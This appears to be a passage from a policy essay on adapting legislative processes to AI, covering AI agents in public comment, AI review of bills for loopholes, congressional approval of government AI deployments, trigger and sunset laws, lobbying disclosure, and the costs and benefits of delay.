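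In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens spend nothing on politics because each has too little to gain. If a rule costs a million households $20 a year each, and objecting to it takes an evening, hardly anyone will object. An AI agent that could object on their behalf for a few cents would remove most of the effort, although each household could still leave it to others.

Public meetings in their present form could not cope with AI agents speaking for residents. If one resident in a hundred sent an agent to speak for three minutes in a city of 100,000, the council would have to listen for 50 hours. Software would have to combine the agents' views, and whoever controlled that software could shape the result, as could a company that supplied most of the agents. An agent might also express a firm opinion on zoning for someone who had never thought about it.

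Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public engagement needs to take some effort, because otherwise officials can't tell what people care about. But effort also depends on how much free time people have, so it is a poor measure of how much a decision matters to them. Caputo's more modest version, which SB 1159 would allow, avoids most of these problems. The agent only warns its user that an important decision is coming, and the user decides whether to take part.

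### Testing bills before they pass

Legislatures could take the simple precaution of searching a bill for defects before the vote, much as Ringe and Folkerts searched German law. A drafting office would ask several models how someone could follow the bill's wording yet defeat its purpose. Lawyers would check the plausible answers and correct the text.

Checking a bill for gaps before it passes might add a few weeks of work, but it could save years of trying to agree on a fix later. At that stage few people are making money from the gaps, so fewer will lobby to keep them. Estonia's error-finding tool caught the fault in the country's gambling tax law only after the law was in force.

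The search would miss gaps in older laws unless the legislature tested those laws too. It would also produce a list of ways to exploit the bill, which the office would have to keep confidential until lawyers had corrected the text. A sponsor who put a loophole in deliberately could ignore the warning. Publishing the unresolved findings would make it harder to ignore them quietly, but it would also show everyone else how to use the loophole.

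### Approval before the government automates

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban AI by default from certain government uses, possibly including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. The president could then ask Congress to approve a particular system, describing its test results, planned safeguards and permitted operators. Congress could set an expiry date, or make the approval void if officials failed to maintain a safeguard. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

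Some officials would refuse orders that software built to obey would carry out. Automating their work would remove that protection, and this safeguard is meant to replace it. If a few systems could do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head, who already needs Senate confirmation.

The proposal deliberately adds agreement time, and more than the comparison with confirmation suggests. The Senate confirms a department head by a simple majority, but approving an AI system would need the usual 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House. A minority of senators could therefore block a system that helped detectives find missing children. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry, but thinks automating the executive without more oversight would be worse. Congress could limit the delay by guaranteeing a vote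 within 90 days and letting a simple majority decide, much as it has done for some trade agreements.

The default ban would matter more than the details of the vote. At present, if a president deploys a system under existing powers, Congress has to pass a law to stop it. The president can veto that law, so opponents may need two thirds of both chambers. Under the proposal, the president would need Congress's consent to deploy the system. Few presidents would want to sign a ban that limits them in this way.

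The proposal would let agencies develop and test systems without approval, so an agency might run one for years and call it a test. The Institute for Law & AI thinks careful drafting can prevent this. Congress would also need experts who don't work for the executive branch. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the proposed replacement would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties.

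### Triggers and expiry dates

Legislators can also pass laws now that take effect only when a measurement reaches a set level, as Skladany proposes in *Adaptive AI Laws*. If AI caused large job losses, for example, extra unemployment benefits could start automatically. Taxes on the wealthy could rise in steps as inequality grew. Such laws might be easier to agree on in advance, while people are still unsure whether they will gain or lose.

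Automatic adjustment works well for simple measures such as prices. US Social Security pensions have risen with prices since 1975 without a vote each time. If Congress had tied the federal minimum wage to prices in 2009, the wage would have reached about $10.60 by 2024 instead of staying at $7.25.

AI is harder to measure. If a rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain test score, the developer has a reason to make the model score lower, and the test may be out of date before any model reaches that score. Skladany replies that legislators can always amend the law. But an amendment needs the veto players' consent, and anyone who benefits from a badly chosen trigger will try to block it.

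A rule with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win agreement again. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Suppose a company uses a better AI model than its opponents have to hide a profitable clause in a budget. If the clause expired after three years, the company would have to get it renewed to keep the benefit, and by then its opponents would probably have software good enough to find it.

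Putting an expiry date on every law would overwhelm a legislature. If it passes 100 new laws a year, each lasting five years, and renews them all, it has to consider 100 renewals a year from the sixth year and 200 from the eleventh. New clauses would also be easy to hide in hurried renewals. Expiry dates would be more practical for provisions that legislators add late, without a hearing.

### Access to models and disclosure by lobbyists

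Giving legislators, courts and citizens' groups capable models would speed up their work without directly slowing anyone else's. The subscriptions would cost less than the other support they need. A tenants' group can already subscribe to many of the models that lobbyists use, but it may have no lawyer to check the output. A court may be unable to send sealed evidence to an outside company. Public money could pay for the lawyer and for open models that run on the court's own computers, though these may be a few months behind the leading models. Extra funding would still not provide access to models that their owners have not released.

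People also need time to use AI to review a bill. Since 2016, California's constitution has required legislators to publish a bill's final text at least 72 hours before the vote, except in an emergency. Two people could not study an 800-page bill in three days, but a model could find the clauses that affect tenants and leave them time to check those. AI therefore makes a short waiting period more useful.

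If lobbyists had to disclose whether they used AI, most would probably say yes, so officials would learn very little. Making lobbyists publish the amendments they propose and name the client would be more useful. Opponents could then use software to look for the same wording in a bill, as McKay did. AI owners could also disclose whether they had used a model that nobody else could buy, but outsiders would struggle to check the answer.

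California already bans people from using a bot to influence a vote in an election while deceptively hiding that it is a bot, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Legislators could extend that ban to bots that contact officials. This would add little work for honest users, who would only have to disclose that they were using a bot.

### Dickinson's case for doing less

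Some legal scholars would reject much of this list. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves. He says new technologies tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. Legislators can't know how a technology will develop, so they turn their guesses into rules. They also depend on large companies for expertise, and those companies favour rules they can meet more easily than smaller rivals can.

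Dickinson prefers general rules about fraud, contracts and harm, which courts can apply to new facts. He uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law from the 1980s, to show how specific rules can go wrong. Prosecutors used it against a man who had permission to search a police database but did so for personal reasons. The Supreme Court rejected their interpretation in 2021, partly because it could have criminalized embellishing a dating profile.

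California's new law gives his argument some support. A ban on submitting a comment in someone's name without their consent would apply whether a campaign used AI or a mailing list, so officials would not have to work out which. His warning about large companies also applies to triggers, since AI developers would probably help design the tests.

Dickinson's preference for courts is less convincing when nobody is in a position to sue. People harmed by a hidden tax clause may never learn about it, and even if they do, the clause is valid law. Crowded courts also favour organisations that litigate often. General rules about fraud don't settle whether a president may hand criminal investigations to software. Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible and denies that he is defending the status quo. He also criticises slow rulemaking, because the technology a rule was written for may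 have changed by the time the rule arrives.

### When delay protects a harmful rule

A delay that protects citizens from harmful changes also keeps harmful existing rules in place for longer. The House of Lords could use its power to block bad bills, but in 1831 it used that power to block parliamentary reform. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a change is to be harmful and how long a mistake would last.

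Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, G the benefit lost when a good change has to wait, and L the damage if a harmful one goes through. If the delay stops every harmful change, it is worth having when:

p > G / (G + L)

Suppose a safeguard delays each change by one year, a good change would bring $10 million a year, and a harmful one would cost $10 million a year. If legislators could repeal a mistake within a year, the delay is worthwhile only if more than half of the changes are harmful. If repeal would take ten years, each harmful change would cost $100 million in total, and the threshold falls to about 9 percent. Both thresholds are higher in practice because real checks miss some mistakes.

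Delay is therefore easiest to justify when a change would be hard to undo, such as dismissing most of a police force's investigators and replacing them with software. It is much harder to justify for a reform that legislators could easily reverse, especially if people are suffering under the current rule. A 72-hour notice period would delay such a reform by three days, while a requirement for 60 Senate votes can block it for decades.

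When a reform is urgent, legislators can pass it at once with a short expiry date and do the slower checks before renewing it. This helps people who can't wait, but temporary measures can become permanent. Britain's Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure and has renewed it ever since.
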